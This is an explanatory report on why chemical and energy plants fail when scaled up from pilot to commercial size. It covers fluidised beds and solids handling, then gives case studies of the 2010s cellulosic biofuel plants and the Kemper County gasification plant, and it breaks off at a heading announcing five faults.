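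If the reaction gives off heat, that region also becomes hot. The large tank as a whole is harder to cool too, because it produces 1,000 times as much heat as the small one but has only 100 times the wall area. If the small tank needed cooling water 5°C colder than its contents, the large one would need coolant 50°C colder. Insufficient cooling can be dangerous, since many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10°C rise, while the heat escaping through the walls increases only in proportion to the temperature difference. Once the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling removes it, the tank gets hotter and the reaction speeds up further. Cleaver says that such runaway reactions have caused serious accidents "all too frequently".

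Designers can add cooling coils, pump the liquid through an external cooler, or feed one ingredient in slowly enough that the reaction never releases heat faster than the cooling can remove it. Slow feeding reduces output, because a tank with a tenth of the cooling per litre may need ten times as long for each batch.

Engineers can calculate all of this in advance from bench measurements of the reaction's heat, its speed at several temperatures and the properties of the liquid. If a simple stirred tank overheats because it is large, the designers probably neglected a calculation. But the calculation is much less reliable when the tank also contains solid particles. *Challenges in the scale-up of particulate processes* (Bell, 2005), by an engineer at the chemical company DuPont, describes a literature review undertaken to find a rule for the power needed to stir such a tank. The reviewers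 found many formulas, mostly based on vessels that were too small, and concluded that no simple rule exists.

### Bubbles in fluidised beds

A fluidised bed is a vessel of small particles with gas blowing upwards through them. Above a certain gas speed, the particles float and the bed churns like a boiling liquid. The churning evens out the temperature, which makes the bed useful for reactions that release a lot of heat. *100 Years of Scaling Up Fluidized Beds* (Chew, LaMarche and Cocco, 2023) reports that a fluidised-bed process makes 90 per cent of acrylonitrile, an ingredient of acrylic fibre.

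In a fluidised bed, much of the gas rises as bubbles. A bubble contains few catalyst particles, so most of its gas has to pass into the denser part of the bed to react. Bubbles merge and grow as they rise. The walls of a laboratory tube limit their size, but in a vessel several metres wide they can become much larger. A large bubble rises faster and has less surface area relative to its volume, so more of its gas can leave the bed unreacted. Krishna (1988) also cites measurements by Werther showing that bubbles of the same size rise at different speeds in beds of different widths.

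Kunii and Levenspiel (1991), in *Fluidization Engineering*, wrote of the field's "proud successes and its spectacular flops", and complained that most research used small equipment even though designers knew that large beds behave very differently. In the 1940s, engineers enlarged fluidised beds by 20 to 150 times from pilot to commercial scale, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 times for ordinary reactors. Scale-up in these smaller steps could still be fast. Chew and colleagues note that oil companies built a pilot for cracking petroleum in a fluidised bed in 1941 and had a full-scale unit running in 1942. By 1945 the United States had 35 such units.

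The Hydrocol plant at Brownsville, Texas, may have failed because of bubbling. It used the Fischer–Tropsch reaction, which turns carbon monoxide and hydrogen into liquid fuel. The reaction gives off enough heat to warm the ingredients by about 1,600°C if none escaped, so a fluidised bed was a sensible choice. The reactor was 18 metres tall and 4 metres wide, with a nominal capacity of 180,000 tonnes a year. The plant ran only briefly before its owners shut it in 1956.

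Krishna and Sie (2000), in *Design and scale-up of the Fischer–Tropsch bubble column slurry reactor*, attribute the closure to "technical, as well as economic problems", so bubbles may or may not have been the cause. If they were, the designers lacked a figure for how much gas would bypass the catalyst in a bed 4 metres wide. Nobody at the time could have calculated it, but the designers might have measured it, at some expense, by blowing gas through an equally wide bed of catalyst without the reaction. Hydrocol's basic idea was workable. In 1989 the South African company Sasol started a commercial Fischer–Tropsch reactor with a bubbling bed, which had considerable advantages over the company's earlier design.

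Matching dimensionless numbers helps less with fluidized beds than with wings. Knowlton, Karri and Issangya say the method generally cannot be applied to pilot plants and is more useful for cold models that help improve an existing plant. A pilot plant has to use the real gas and particles, while a cold model can use different ones to make the numbers match. Mabrouk, Radmanesh and colleagues write in *Scale Effects on Fluidized Bed Hydrodynamics* that engineers have not agreed on the smallest useful size for a laboratory bed.

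Botton (1999) argues from experiments that a laboratory can supply the information needed to scale up a catalytic fluidised bed, because all the bed's physical properties depend on a single measurable gas speed. However, AIChE's *Scale Up of Fluidized Bed Reactors* lists bubble growth, solids mixing and the forces between particles among what engineers still have to measure at large scale. Botton's method may work for catalysts that fluidise smoothly, but it is less likely to work for sticky particles or mixtures of particle sizes.

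### Why solids are harder to predict than liquids

The same equations describe the flow of water in a teaspoon and in a lake, and they require only a few measured properties. Engineers have no comparable equations for powders. Bell calls particles almost a fourth state of matter, because the same powder can carry a load like a solid, compress like a gas, and pour out of a silo like a liquid.

A powder's behaviour also depends on its history. Lifting settled particles in a horizontal pipe can take a faster gas flow than keeping them moving, so a pipe that ran well before a shutdown may stay blocked afterwards at the same flow. Crystals break as they pass through pumps and dryers, so each step changes the material that enters the next.

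The particles also cause difficulty because they are not scaled up with the vessel. Enlarging them in proportion would change the chemistry. Krishna and Sie note that in a typical Fischer–Tropsch catalyst, the reaction slows once particles exceed about half a millimetre, because the reactants take too long to diffuse inside.

Engineers can solve some of these problems, for example by choosing an outlet wide enough to stop powder from forming an arch across it. But some powders leave a narrow channel down the middle of a silo while the rest stays in place. Two standard formulas for the outlet width that would make the channel collapse rarely give the same result, and sometimes the result is wider than the silo.

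Pilot plants can also hide problems with handling solids. AIChE's *Solids Handling Challenges during Process Scale-up* (2017) points out that the quantities in a pilot are small enough for people to keep material moving by hand. A worker with a rod can clear a blocked hopper in a pilot plant, but not a blocked silo several storeys high.

Bell describes a company that wanted to blow a hot, abrasive material through a pipe instead of using mechanical conveyors. The equipment maker tested the idea successfully, but only at room temperature and in a stainless steel pipe with about a third of the cross-section the plant needed. The company planned to run the new system beside its existing conveyors for an extended trial. It then cancelled the trial because of cost and other priorities, and installed the system in a critical part of a new plant. Pressure surges in the full-size pipe forced the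 joints apart, and the leaking material wore them away. After months of lost production, the company scrapped the system and went back to conveyors. The cancelled trial would probably have shown how the joints would behave at full size with hot material.

In another of Bell's cases, the customer already had the missing information. The customer ordered a mill to grind 100 kg of lead a minute but, to protect a trade secret, did not mention that the lead would arrive in 30 kg lumps every 20 seconds. The maker assumed a steady stream, and the mill broke as soon as it started.

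These cases agree with *A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology* (Merrow, 1986), which found that solids plants perform badly more because of physical and mechanical difficulties than because of chemistry. Output at these plants may have improved since RAND recorded its low figures. Bell cites later work by Merrow on 508 plants from 1996 to 1998, in which plants fed with raw solids reached 77 per cent of capacity in their first year, compared with less than 40 per cent in the earlier data. Bell cautions that the later plants may have contained less new technology.

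### Impurities in recycle loops

Some differences between a bench test and a plant come from how long the process runs and how its steps are linked, and have little to do with size. For example, impurities build up in the solvent plant's recycle loop, which receives half a kilogram of them every hour.

Designers usually limit the build-up with a purge, a small stream that operators draw off and discard. Suppose the operators purge 1 per cent of the recycled oil, or 50 kg an hour. The impurity stops accumulating when the purge removes it as fast as it enters, which happens when it makes up 1 per cent of the recycled oil, 100 times its concentration in the fresh oil. If the loop holds ten tonnes of oil, the impurity takes over a week to get most of the way to that level and nearly a month to settle. A chemist who tests the catalyst on fresh oil for an afternoon therefore doesn't find out how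 it performs at the higher concentration.

Designers can do this arithmetic in minutes if they know that the impurity exists and where it goes. They still need an experiment to learn what the impurity does to the catalyst, but the experiment can be small, because a mini-plant with the same recycle ratio and the same proportion of oil in the loop reaches the same concentration in the same time. *Scaleup Issues from Bench to Pilot* (Gertenbach and Cooper, 2009) found that laboratory work on turning plant matter into fuels and chemicals often neglects or completely ignores recycle streams.

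Crystallisation is a harder case. The leftover liquid that a plant recycles can carry impurities that markedly change the crystals' growth and purity. Bell warns that a pilot plant may not be able to reproduce those impurities exactly, because they come from the full-scale plant.

### Many small reactors instead of one large one

A company can avoid much of the scale-up by building many copies of a small reactor. The multi-tubular reactor does this inside a single shell, where boiling water or another coolant surrounds a bundle of narrow tubes packed with catalyst. Engineers can test one full-size tube in a pilot plant and then build the commercial reactor by adding more tubes, each with the same ratio of wall area to volume as the one they tested.

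According to Krishna and Sie, a Shell plant at Bintulu, Malaysia, has used such reactors for the Fischer–Tropsch reaction since 1993. Each reactor makes about 3,000 barrels a day. The oil company bp built a smaller tubular plant at Nikiski, Alaska, in 2002. It made about 300 barrels a day and, according to Decarbonisation Technology (2025), beat all its performance targets before it closed in 2009, although that account appears to come from the companies behind the technology.

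Scaling up by adding more tubes has its own difficulties. Heat moves slowly through packed catalyst, so a tube that is too wide can develop hot spots or a runaway reaction. The gas also has to divide evenly between the tubes, which engineers cannot check by testing only one. Adding tubes does little to ease scale-up in the rest of the plant, where separators and recycle loops still have to handle the whole flow.

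The main drawback of using many small vessels is cost. By a common rule of thumb, the cost of equipment rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6. A vessel with 1,000 times the volume therefore costs about 63 times as much, while 1,000 small vessels cost 1,000 times as much unless mass production makes them cheaper. Packing the tubes into one shell saves some of this cost because the tubes share coolant, pipes and supports.

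A single large vessel can also succeed. In 1993 Sasol started a Fischer–Tropsch reactor 5 metres wide and 22 metres tall, in which gas bubbles through liquid and powdered catalyst. It was designed to make about 2,500 barrels a day, nearly as much as one of Shell's tubular reactors. Sie and Krishna (1999) proposed scaling up such reactors by a method that might make a demonstration plant unnecessary.

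### What simulation can predict

Engineers simulate flow using computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which divides a vessel into small cells and calculates how material, momentum and heat pass between them. The equations for a single liquid are well known. A fluidised bed is much harder to simulate because the model has to represent the gas, the particles and the drag between them.

According to *Filtered models for reacting gas-particle flows* (2012), simulating a large reactor with grid cells ten particle diameters wide would take too much computation to be practical. With particles a tenth of a millimetre across, a reactor of Hydrocol's dimensions would need more than 200 billion such cells. It would also contain roughly 100 trillion particles, too many to track individually.

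Engineers therefore use larger cells, which miss the small clusters and gaps that let gas slip past the particles. In one earlier test, simulations with coarse cells predicted that a bubbling bed would convert more ozone than it did. Overestimating conversion in this way would lead a designer to build a reactor that was too small. Researchers now add formulas that estimate the effect of the missing detail. *Meso-scale modeling* (2015) reports that, with such a correction, a simulation of ozone breaking down in a bed with fast-moving gas agreed with experiment. Without one, even simulations with fine cells gave unreliable predictions of how many particles the gas carries along in such beds.

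Recent validation studies, which check simulations against measurements, mostly concern small beds. *Benchmarking of a preliminary MFiX-Exa code* (2019) tested a program on a 44 mm wide bed of poppy seeds. The calculated pattern of gas and seeds was close to earlier results, but the program did not reproduce a sharp change near the walls. *Enhancing semi-resolved CFD-DEM for dilute to dense particle-fluid systems* (2025) compared a new method with experiments on a bed containing two sizes of particle. The method accurately calculated how high the bed rose at five flow speeds between 0.141 and 0.170 metres a second, with both fine and coarse cells.

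These are useful tests of how fluids and particles interact, but they are weak evidence about a gas-fed reactor 4 metres wide. The walls of a 44 mm bed prevent the large bubbles that cause problems in a wide reactor. Bed height is also a poor guide to how much of the gas reacts. A more convincing test would be to predict the conversion in a large commercial reactor before anyone measured it, but companies rarely publish the measurements.

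More computing power would help with some of these problems, since smaller cells need fewer corrections. But it would not supply the particles' properties, such as their shape, their stickiness and how easily they break. Bell reported in 2005 that research groups could calculate significantly different stresses for the same silo, even from the same particle properties. Bell also thought that nobody could yet design a process from modelling alone. Simulation has improved since, but in 2023 Chew and colleagues still listed drag and the mixture of particle sizes as its weak points.

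A simulation can be valuable without replacing every test. Chew and colleagues estimated that leaving out one stage of scale-up saves three years and $30 million. They still kept experiments in the procedure, both to check the simulations and to catch unexpected behaviour.

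## Why did the cellulosic biofuel plants of the 2010s fail?

Cellulosic biofuel is made from the woody parts of plants, such as straw, wood chips and corn stover (the stalks and leaves left after a maize harvest). In the 2010s several companies built first-of-a-kind plants to make it. These plants processed a variable solid feedstock and used several new process steps at once, the combination that did worst in the RAND and IPA data. Most closed within a few years, some for physical reasons and others because of money or policy.

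### How to make fuel from straw or wood

Straw consists mostly of cellulose and hemicellulose, which are long chains of sugar molecules, and lignin, which stiffens them. A biofuel plant that uses enzymes turns the sugars into ethanol in five steps.

1. Machines break open the bales, remove stones and soil, and shred the straw.
2. Pretreatment loosens the straw's structure with hot steam, sometimes with added acid.
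3. Enzymes cut the chains into simple sugars over several days.
4. Yeast ferments the sugars into ethanol. Ordinary yeast cannot use xylose, the main sugar in hemicellulose, so the plants need modified strains.
5. Distillation separates the ethanol from the water, and a boiler burns the leftover lignin.

Distillation was an old technique, but steps 2, 3 and 4 were new at commercial scale. Farms and paper mills already used the machines in step 1, though few people had run them on so much straw.

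Losses in these steps multiply, so a modest shortfall in each can greatly reduce a plant's output. A dry tonne of straw with 370 kg of cellulose and 230 kg of hemicellulose could yield at most about 435 litres of ethanol. Suppose, using invented percentages, that pretreatment preserves 90 per cent of the sugar, the enzymes release 80 per cent of what is left, and the yeast converts 90 per cent of that. The plant then makes about 280 litres. If each step does ten percentage points worse, it makes about 195 litres, almost a third less.

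The other route is gasification. The plant heats wood until it turns mainly into carbon monoxide and hydrogen, removes the tar, and passes the gas over a catalyst to form alcohols. Companies had long made methanol from coal this way, so the new parts were the wood gasifier and a catalyst that favours ethanol.

The American company KiOR instead mixed wood chips with hot catalyst, adapting the fluidised-bed cracking that refineries use on petroleum. It condensed the vapour into oil, separated the water, treated the oil with hydrogen to remove oxygen, and distilled the result into petrol and diesel. The later steps resembled ordinary refining, but cracking wood was new at commercial scale and produced an oil that refineries had not handled before.

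### The American mandate and what the plants produced

A 2007 law required American fuel suppliers to use rising amounts of renewable fuel, from 9 billion gallons in 2008 to 36 billion in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)*. Of the 2022 total, 16 billion gallons had to be cellulosic. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expects output to fall short of the cellulosic target, it must lower the requirement to match. For example, EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2022) changed the targets for 2021 and 2022. The table shows four of the years in millions of gallons, with output rounded.

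| Year | Target in the 2007 law | Requirement after EPA's cuts | Fuel that earned credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2017 | 5,500 | 311 | about 250 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | about 650 |

The last column overstates the industry's success because EPA has also counted biogas since 2014. Most of this biogas comes from landfills, and it accounts for nearly all of the growth. Liquid cellulosic fuel came to roughly 2 million gallons in 2015 and 10 million in 2017, about 0.2 per cent of the original target for 2017.

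Even with biogas, output fell short of EPA's original requirements for 2023 and 2024. In a petition to EPA, the refiners' trade association AFPM (2023) estimated that 2023 output would reach 759 million gallons, against a requirement of 840 million. After another shortfall in 2024, EPA (2025) partly waived that year's requirement, lowering it from 1.09 billion to 1.01 billion (Voegele 2025).

When EPA lowers the requirement, it must also let fuel suppliers buy credits in place of cellulosic fuel. These credits cost $2.23 each for 2021 (Krueger, 2022, *EPA sets prices for 2021, 2022 cellulosic waiver credits*). The mandate therefore gave investors less security than the 2007 targets suggest. But any plant that worked still had a market, because EPA set each requirement at the amount it expected plants to produce.

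### Eight plants

The table lists the best-known plants. Costs are approximate and come mostly from the companies' own announcements.

| Plant | Start-up | Planned output (million gallons a year) | Cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range Fuels, Georgia | 2010 | 20 at first | $320 million committed | Closed in 2011 |
| KiOR, Mississippi | 2012 | 13 | Over $200 million | Stopped in 2013 |
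| Beta Renewables, Italy | 2013 | Up to 20 | €150 million | Closed in 2017; restarted by a new owner in 2022 |
| POET-DSM, Iowa | 2014 | 20 | $275 million | Stopped commercial production in 2019 |
| Abengoa, Kansas | 2014 | 25 | $500 million | Closed in 2015 |
| Raízen, Brazil (first plant) | 2014 | 10 | $100 million | Stopped in 2025 |
| DuPont, Iowa | 2015 | 30 | $225 million | Offered for sale in 2017 |
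| Clariant, Romania | 2022 | 17 | Over €100 million planned | Closed in 2023 |

### Range Fuels and KiOR

Range Fuels began building its gasification plant at Soperton, Georgia, in 2007, with a federal grant of up to $76 million. It hoped to eventually make 100 million gallons of fuel a year. The plant made some methanol and a single batch of ethanol before it closed in early 2011, and another fuel company bought it for about $5 million. Range Fuels never published a full account of what went wrong, but the usual explanation is trouble with the gasifier, including feeding wood into it. If that is right, testing a full-size feeder and gasifier first could have revealed the problem before the company paid for the rest of the plant.

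Much more is known about KiOR, because its investors and the government went to court. The company built its plant in Columbus, Mississippi, to make up to 13 million gallons of fuel a year, according to a company filing quoted in Biofuels Digest's *KiOR* (2016). When KiOR went public in 2011, it told investors that its demonstration unit had produced 67 gallons per dry ton of wood.

In a court complaint, the SEC (2016), which regulates American share sales, alleged that this figure depended on three assumptions KiOR had not disclosed:

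- KiOR had used a commercial catalyst in the tests but planned to use its own in production. Some tests of its own catalyst had given lower yields.
- It assumed that it would have to replace 0.83 per cent of the catalyst at a time when some internal documents put the rate in the demonstration unit at 7 per cent, more than eight times as much.
- It assumed that it could recover nearly all the fuel that normally escapes with water and gas. Some estimates put that loss at 10 to 30 per cent, and KiOR had still not solved the problem when it went bankrupt.

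Without these assumptions, some internal documents put typical yields at 44 to 55 gallons a ton. A court issued a final judgment against KiOR's successor three days after the SEC filed its complaint, according to NYU, so the company never contested the allegations at trial. Investors sued separately, claiming that executives had knowingly misled them about yields and costs, according to a ruling in *Berry et al v. Cannon et al* (Justia).

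The plant's output depended heavily on its yield. The plant could take in 500 dry tons of wood a day. Alt Energy Stocks' *KiOR* describes how staff could work out that the forecast of more than 11 million gallons a year required a yield of 73 gallons a ton, even if the plant ran 85 per cent of the time. At 44 to 55 gallons a ton, it would have made only 6.8 to 8.5 million gallons a year.

KiOR's plant made about 890,000 gallons in total before the company stopped production in December 2013. At full feed and the demonstration unit's typical yields, it could have made that much in five or six weeks. It had been producing oil for about a year, so it must have stood idle for much of that time, run at a low rate, or yielded far less than the demonstration unit. Fortune describes it as "riddled with problems".

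KiOR knew from its demonstration unit that yields were low and that the catalyst was lost quickly, but it built the plant hoping to solve both problems later. Misleading investors did not cause these problems, but it may have helped KiOR raise money that it might not have raised with a more accurate account. Oil cost roughly $90 to $110 a barrel when the Range Fuels and KiOR plants closed, so cheap oil does not explain either closure.

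### Dirty bales and indebted owners

The reasons are more mixed for the four enzyme plants that opened in the United States and Italy between 2013 and 2015. Abengoa's plant at Hugoton, Kansas, ran for little more than a year. Its Spanish parent, which had large debts from other energy projects, filed for creditor protection in November 2015, and the plant closed the next month. It sold for $48.5 million, about a tenth of what it had cost. Beta Renewables' parent also became insolvent, largely because of a cost overrun on a plastics plant in Texas, and Beta's plant at Crescentino, Italy, closed as a result. Versalis bought the Crescentino plant and restarted it in 2022, which suggests that the process was at least workable.

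DuPont put its plant in Nevada, Iowa, up for sale in 2017, after merging with Dow. The plant was still far from steady full production. The German company Verbio bought it and used it to make biogas from stover instead.

At Emmetsburg, also in Iowa, POET and DSM struggled with pretreatment for three years, replacing equipment and getting into a legal dispute with its supplier. In 2017 they announced that they had solved the problem and were getting 70 gallons of ethanol per ton, about two thirds of the theoretical maximum in the example above. Two years later they stopped commercial production and blamed EPA for exempting too many refineries from the mandate. If their 2017 claim was accurate, the plant may have closed because of policy after its main technical fault had been fixed. But a good yield does not show that the plant could run at full capacity, and the companies did not publish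 enough production data to settle the question.

The feedstock made all four plants harder to run. Farm machinery picks up soil and stones with the stover. Stones break shredders, and sand wears away screws and pumps. Some minerals in the soil neutralise the acid that certain plants use in pretreatment. If minerals make up 5 per cent of clean stover and 15 per cent of a dirty batch, a plant that takes in 1,000 tons a day has to handle an extra 100 tons of dirt each day. Damp bales can rot, clump and clog the feeders.

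All four companies or their parents had run pilot or demonstration plants, but bales are much easier to handle at pilot scale. A bale weighs about half a ton, so a pilot that uses a ton a day opens only two, and a worker can pick out the stones. A plant that uses 1,000 tons a day has to open a bale every 43 seconds.

A long pilot run on ordinary bales could have measured how quickly dirt wears out the equipment and how much sugar the pretreatment loses, but not how often a full-size feeder jams. A company could have measured that by building one commercial bale line by itself and running it for a season, at a small fraction of the plant's cost. The U.S. Department of Energy later set up a group of national laboratories to study how biomass varies and flows through machinery, which suggests that some of the necessary data did not yet exist.

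Bacteria were another risk, because they also grow in the warm sugar solution that feeds the yeast. Contamination may have reduced yields, but none of the owners gave it as a reason for closing their plants.

Oil prices fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $50 in January 2015, just after the plants in Kansas and Emmetsburg had opened. This hurt them, but low output probably hurt them more. A $50 fall in the price of a barrel is about $1.20 a gallon. If the owners of a $275 million plant need to recover 10 per cent of its cost each year, they need about $1.40 a gallon when the plant makes 20 million gallons a year, but $5.50 when it makes only 5 million. Cheap oil and uncertain policy mattered mainly because they gave owners less reason to keep paying for repairs.

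### Clariant at Podari

The Swiss chemical company Clariant started later, and Shell had agreed to buy the whole output of its plant at Podari, Romania, according to Fuels & Lubes' *Clariant announces closure of sunliquid® bioethanol plant in Romania*. Clariant had also run a demonstration plant in Germany since 2012. That plant could make about 1,000 tonnes of ethanol a year, one-fiftieth of Podari's capacity.

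Clariant's plant in Podari, Romania, began production in the second quarter of 2022. By December it had not reached its target yields, and Clariant announced a write-down of about 225 million Swiss francs (*Impairment of bioethanol plant in Romania*, 2022). The company had originally planned to invest more than €100 million. Since a company cannot write off more than an asset's recorded value, the plant probably cost at least twice that minimum.

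Clariant listed three innovations at the plant: pretreatment without chemicals, enzymes made on site from the plant's own feedstock, and yeast that ferments both main types of sugar at once. If each counts as a new step, these steps and the solid feedstock alone lower the expected output in the RAND equation by 47 percentage points.

A year later Clariant (2023) closed the plant because further ramp-up would have needed substantial new capital. It wrote down about another 110 million francs on the plant and some other assets, and made provisions of 60 to 90 million. Clariant did not say in its announcements which step fell short, so outsiders cannot tell whether the demonstration plant had shown signs of the problem. But the main cause was clearly technical, because Podari had a buyer and still missed its yield targets.

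### Raízen's expansion and retreat

Raízen, a Brazilian sugar and ethanol company part-owned by Shell, kept building plants after most other companies had stopped. Its raw material was easier to obtain because sugar mills already collect and crush cane. The leftover fibre, called bagasse, is therefore already on site and doesn't have to be gathered in thousands of bales.

Raízen's first cellulosic plant opened in 2014 beside the Costa Pinto mill. It cost $100 million and had a planned capacity of 40 million litres a year, according to Biodiesel Magazine's *Iogen announces startup of Brazilian cellulosic ethanol plant*. The technology came from Iogen, a Canadian company that had tested it for more than ten years. *Raizen, Iogen Commence Cellulosic Ethanol Production in Brazil* (Lane, 2014) quotes an early statement that the plant had met no significant hurdles, and reports that Raízen planned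 to make a billion litres a year by 2024. GranBio, another Brazilian company, planned to open a new plant every year until 2020, according to ETIP Bioenergy's *Commercial Cellulosic Ethanol Plants in Brazil*, but never built a second.

Raízen's progress was slower than that early statement suggested. A company executive told Argus Media (2024) that developing the fuel had taken almost 15 years. While Raízen was building its second plant, Bonfim, TB Petroleum quoted a project manager as saying that the delivery of one large piece of equipment had overcome one of the main difficulties of pretreatment. When Bonfim opened, the two plants had a combined capacity of 112 million litres, according to Fuels & Lubes' *Raízen opens world's largest second-generation ethanol plant*. Bonfim accounts for 82 million of that, which leaves 30 million for Costa Pinto, a quarter less than Raízen had announced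 ten years earlier.

Raízen made 16.2 million litres of cellulosic ethanol between April and June 2024 (Williams, *DRY WEATHER CAUSES RAÍZEN TO GRIND 15% MORE SUGARCANE*). This is 58 per cent of the two plants' quarterly capacity, which is respectable given that Bonfim was still ramping up. Raízen also had customers. In late 2023 one of its executives told S&P Global (2023) that buyers had already committed to ten years of output.

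Raízen planned to build 20 plants by 2030 for 24 billion reais, or about 1.2 billion each, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Juros altos, investimentos bilionários e retorno aquém*. It used a standard design to reduce costs. *Brazil Expands Biofuels Industry with new E2G Ethanol Plants* (2026), a press release from the concrete products supplier Penetron, puts Bonfim at about $228 million and a sister plant, Univalem, at $190 million. That is $2.80 and $2.30 per litre of annual capacity, compared with $2.50 at Costa Pinto. Inflation and exchange rates make the comparison rough, but the larger, repeated design does not appear to have greatly reduced costs.

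Raízen stopped cellulosic production at Costa Pinto in January 2025, according to AgFeed. In December 2026 it announced that it would make the fuel only at Univalem, citing its restructuring and market conditions (InfoMoney, *Raízen passará a concentrar produção de E2G na unidade Univalem*, 2026). *Raízen Cuts Cane-Waste Ethanol to One Plant* (2026), by the Rio Times' automated newsroom, adds that Raízen will preserve the other plants but has given no date for restarting them.

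Debt explains much of this retreat. Raízen lost 27.1 billion reais in the year to March 2026, according to TNOnline's *Raízen registra prejuízo de R$ 7,334 bi no 4º tri*, and The Rio Times puts the debt in its restructuring plan at 61.4 billion. Four plants at the costs above would account for less than a tenth of that debt, although Raízen had also spent money on others it had not finished. High interest rates, poor harvests and fires caused much of the company's financial trouble. But Folha de Pernambuco also reports that the cellulosic plants produced less than expected, because the technology was complex, and that they faced competition from cheaper maize ethanol. A shortage of money does not explain why Raízen chose to run only one of its finished plants when it already had the bagasse to supply them. Most likely, the others cost more to run than their fuel would have earned.

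## What went wrong at the Kemper County coal gasification plant?

Southern Company, a large American electricity group, designed the Kemper County plant in Mississippi to turn lignite, a soft brown coal, into gas, capture most of the carbon dioxide and burn the remaining gas to make electricity. Kemper's lignite was almost half water. The process was far better tested than those of Range Fuels or KiOR, since its pilot plant had run for more than 10,000 hours. Southern still gave up on the gasifiers in June 2017, after the plant had cost about three times its approved estimate.

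### How the design worked

The Department of Energy's environmental study of the plant, *The Proposed Action and Alternatives*, describes the process for turning lignite into syngas, a fuel gas containing carbon monoxide and hydrogen. Machines crushed and dried lignite from a mine next door, ground it to powder and fed it into two transport gasifiers. Each was a loop of pipe about 56 metres tall in which hot ash circulated continuously, a design based on the fluidised-bed units that crack petroleum. Air entered at the bottom and burned the carbon left on the ash. The hot ash then heated the fresh lignite so quickly that it broke down into syngas.

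Coolers used the heat of the syngas to make steam, and filters removed the remaining ash. Reactors then combined about 90 per cent of the carbon monoxide with steam to form carbon dioxide and more hydrogen. A cold solvent absorbed hydrogen sulphide and then carbon dioxide. Two gas turbines burned the remaining gas, and their exhaust made more steam for a third turbine. Engineers call this an integrated gasification combined cycle (IGCC) plant.

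The plant was to capture 65 per cent of its carbon dioxide and sell it to oil companies, which inject it into old fields to bring up more oil. According to the National Energy Technology Laboratory's *Kemper County Energy Facility* (2017), the plant could supply 524 megawatts on syngas alone.

The steam system linked the plant's areas closely, so a fault in one could affect several others. *Design Integration and Performance of Syngas Coolers and Steam System* explains that the coal preparation, gasifier and gas-cleaning areas all used steam during start-up or normal running.

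### What the pilot plant had tested

The turbines and the solvent process were commercial products, but the gasifier, the coal feeder and two systems for removing ash came from Southern's pilot plant at Wilsonville, Alabama, and had never run commercially. The Department of Energy also noted in 2010 that nobody had demonstrated the planned carbon dioxide removal at a commercial plant like Kemper.

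*Wilsonville Power Systems Development Facility* (2008) puts the pilot's capacity at two tons of coal an hour. Each Kemper gasifier would take 290 tons, 145 times as much. Energy is a fairer measure, because a ton of wet lignite contains less than half the energy of a ton of good coal. The pilot took in about 15 megawatts of heat and each Kemper gasifier would take in about 900, a 60-fold increase. The eight companies in the Department of Energy's case studies made similar jumps from pilot to demonstration plant, but Southern skipped the demonstration plant and built two full-size gasifiers at once.

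The pilot's experience was also less relevant than its total hours suggest. *Update on Gasification Testing at the Power Systems Development Facility* (Dorminey, Leonard and colleagues, 2008) reports 10,800 hours of gasification by April 2008, of which about 7,800 used a drier coal from the western United States. Many of the hours were run on an older design, because the team replaced about 85 per cent of the gasifier in 2006. When the team tried lignite with more than 40 per cent moisture, the mills could not handle it and the feeders had problems, so they added a dryer. The pilot eventually ran for more than 2,300 hours on Mississippi lignite, though from a different mine.

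Much of Kemper's other equipment was the largest of its kind. According to the National Energy Technology Laboratory, the plant had the world's largest fluidised-bed coal dryers and carbon dioxide compressors, and a high-pressure dust filter system three times the size of any other.

### From approval to demolition

Southern first planned to build the plant near Orlando, Florida, and won a federal grant for it in February 2006. According to the Department of Energy, the local utility withdrew because it was unsure how the government would regulate greenhouse gases. The project moved to Kemper County in December 2008. The federal contribution eventually reached $407 million.

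A 2008 Mississippi law let utilities charge customers for a plant under construction "whether or not" it ever ran, according to *Hoist on your own petard* (2026), an opinion column in the Magnolia Tribune. The state's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity prices, approved Kemper in 2010 but capped how much of the construction cost customers would have to cover. GlobalSpec's *Kemper County IGCC Faces Redesign Challenges* gives the cap as $2.88 billion, while Global Energy Monitor's *Kemper Project* gives $3.2 billion.

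| Date | Estimated cost | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $2.4 billion | Approval, with completion due in 2014 |
| October 2014 | $6.1 billion | Turbines running on natural gas, gasifiers due in early 2016 |
| July 2016 | Over $6.6 billion | First coal fed to a gasifier |
| June 2017 | $7.1–7.5 billion | Gasifier work stopped |

The 2016 figure comes from *This Clean Coal Plant Is the Latest Green Disaster for Mississippi* (Fehrenbacher, 2016). The lower 2017 figure comes from GlobalSpec's *The Three Factors That Doomed Kemper County IGCC*, and the higher one comes from *Whistleblower says utility should repay $382 million in federal aid* (Amy, 2023).

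With the higher figure, the ratio of estimated to actual cost is 0.32, below RAND's average of 0.49 for estimates made during research. The final cost probably includes some items that the first estimate left out, such as the mine and financing, so 0.32 may exaggerate the error. Even so, the estimate that regulators approved was about as inaccurate as one made during research.

Southern suspended the gasifiers on 28 June 2017. It later reached a settlement over the remaining costs, and Daily Energy Insider reported that the turbines would continue to run on natural gas. The company demolished the gasification structure in 2021.

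### How the gasifiers performed

The gasifiers ran on lignite for 224 days in total, and the longest unbroken run lasted 31 days. They reached their full design feed rate, and the plant captured 65 per cent of the carbon dioxide, as planned. The 60-fold scale-up of a fluidised-bed process therefore worked, at least for short periods.

The National Energy Technology Laboratory says that Kemper's gasifiers were available more than 90 per cent of the time once coal feed began, but that the plant could produce syngas at most 38 per cent of the time. The gasifier figure presumably excludes time lost to faults in other equipment.

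Lunsford (2017) says in *Kemper County IGCC*, a presentation on the project, that the gas turbines generated 164,900 megawatt-hours from syngas, which is about 15 days' output at full load. Even if they generated all of it in months seven to twelve after the first coal, it was about 8 per cent of what they could have produced in that time. For a plant that processes solids, has four new steps and bases the usual share of its heat and mass balances on data from earlier plants, the RAND output equation predicts 17 to 38 per cent, depending on the plant's difficulties with waste handling. The comparison is rough because Kemper never officially finished start-up.

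### Five faults

Lunsford describes five faults that remained when work stopped.

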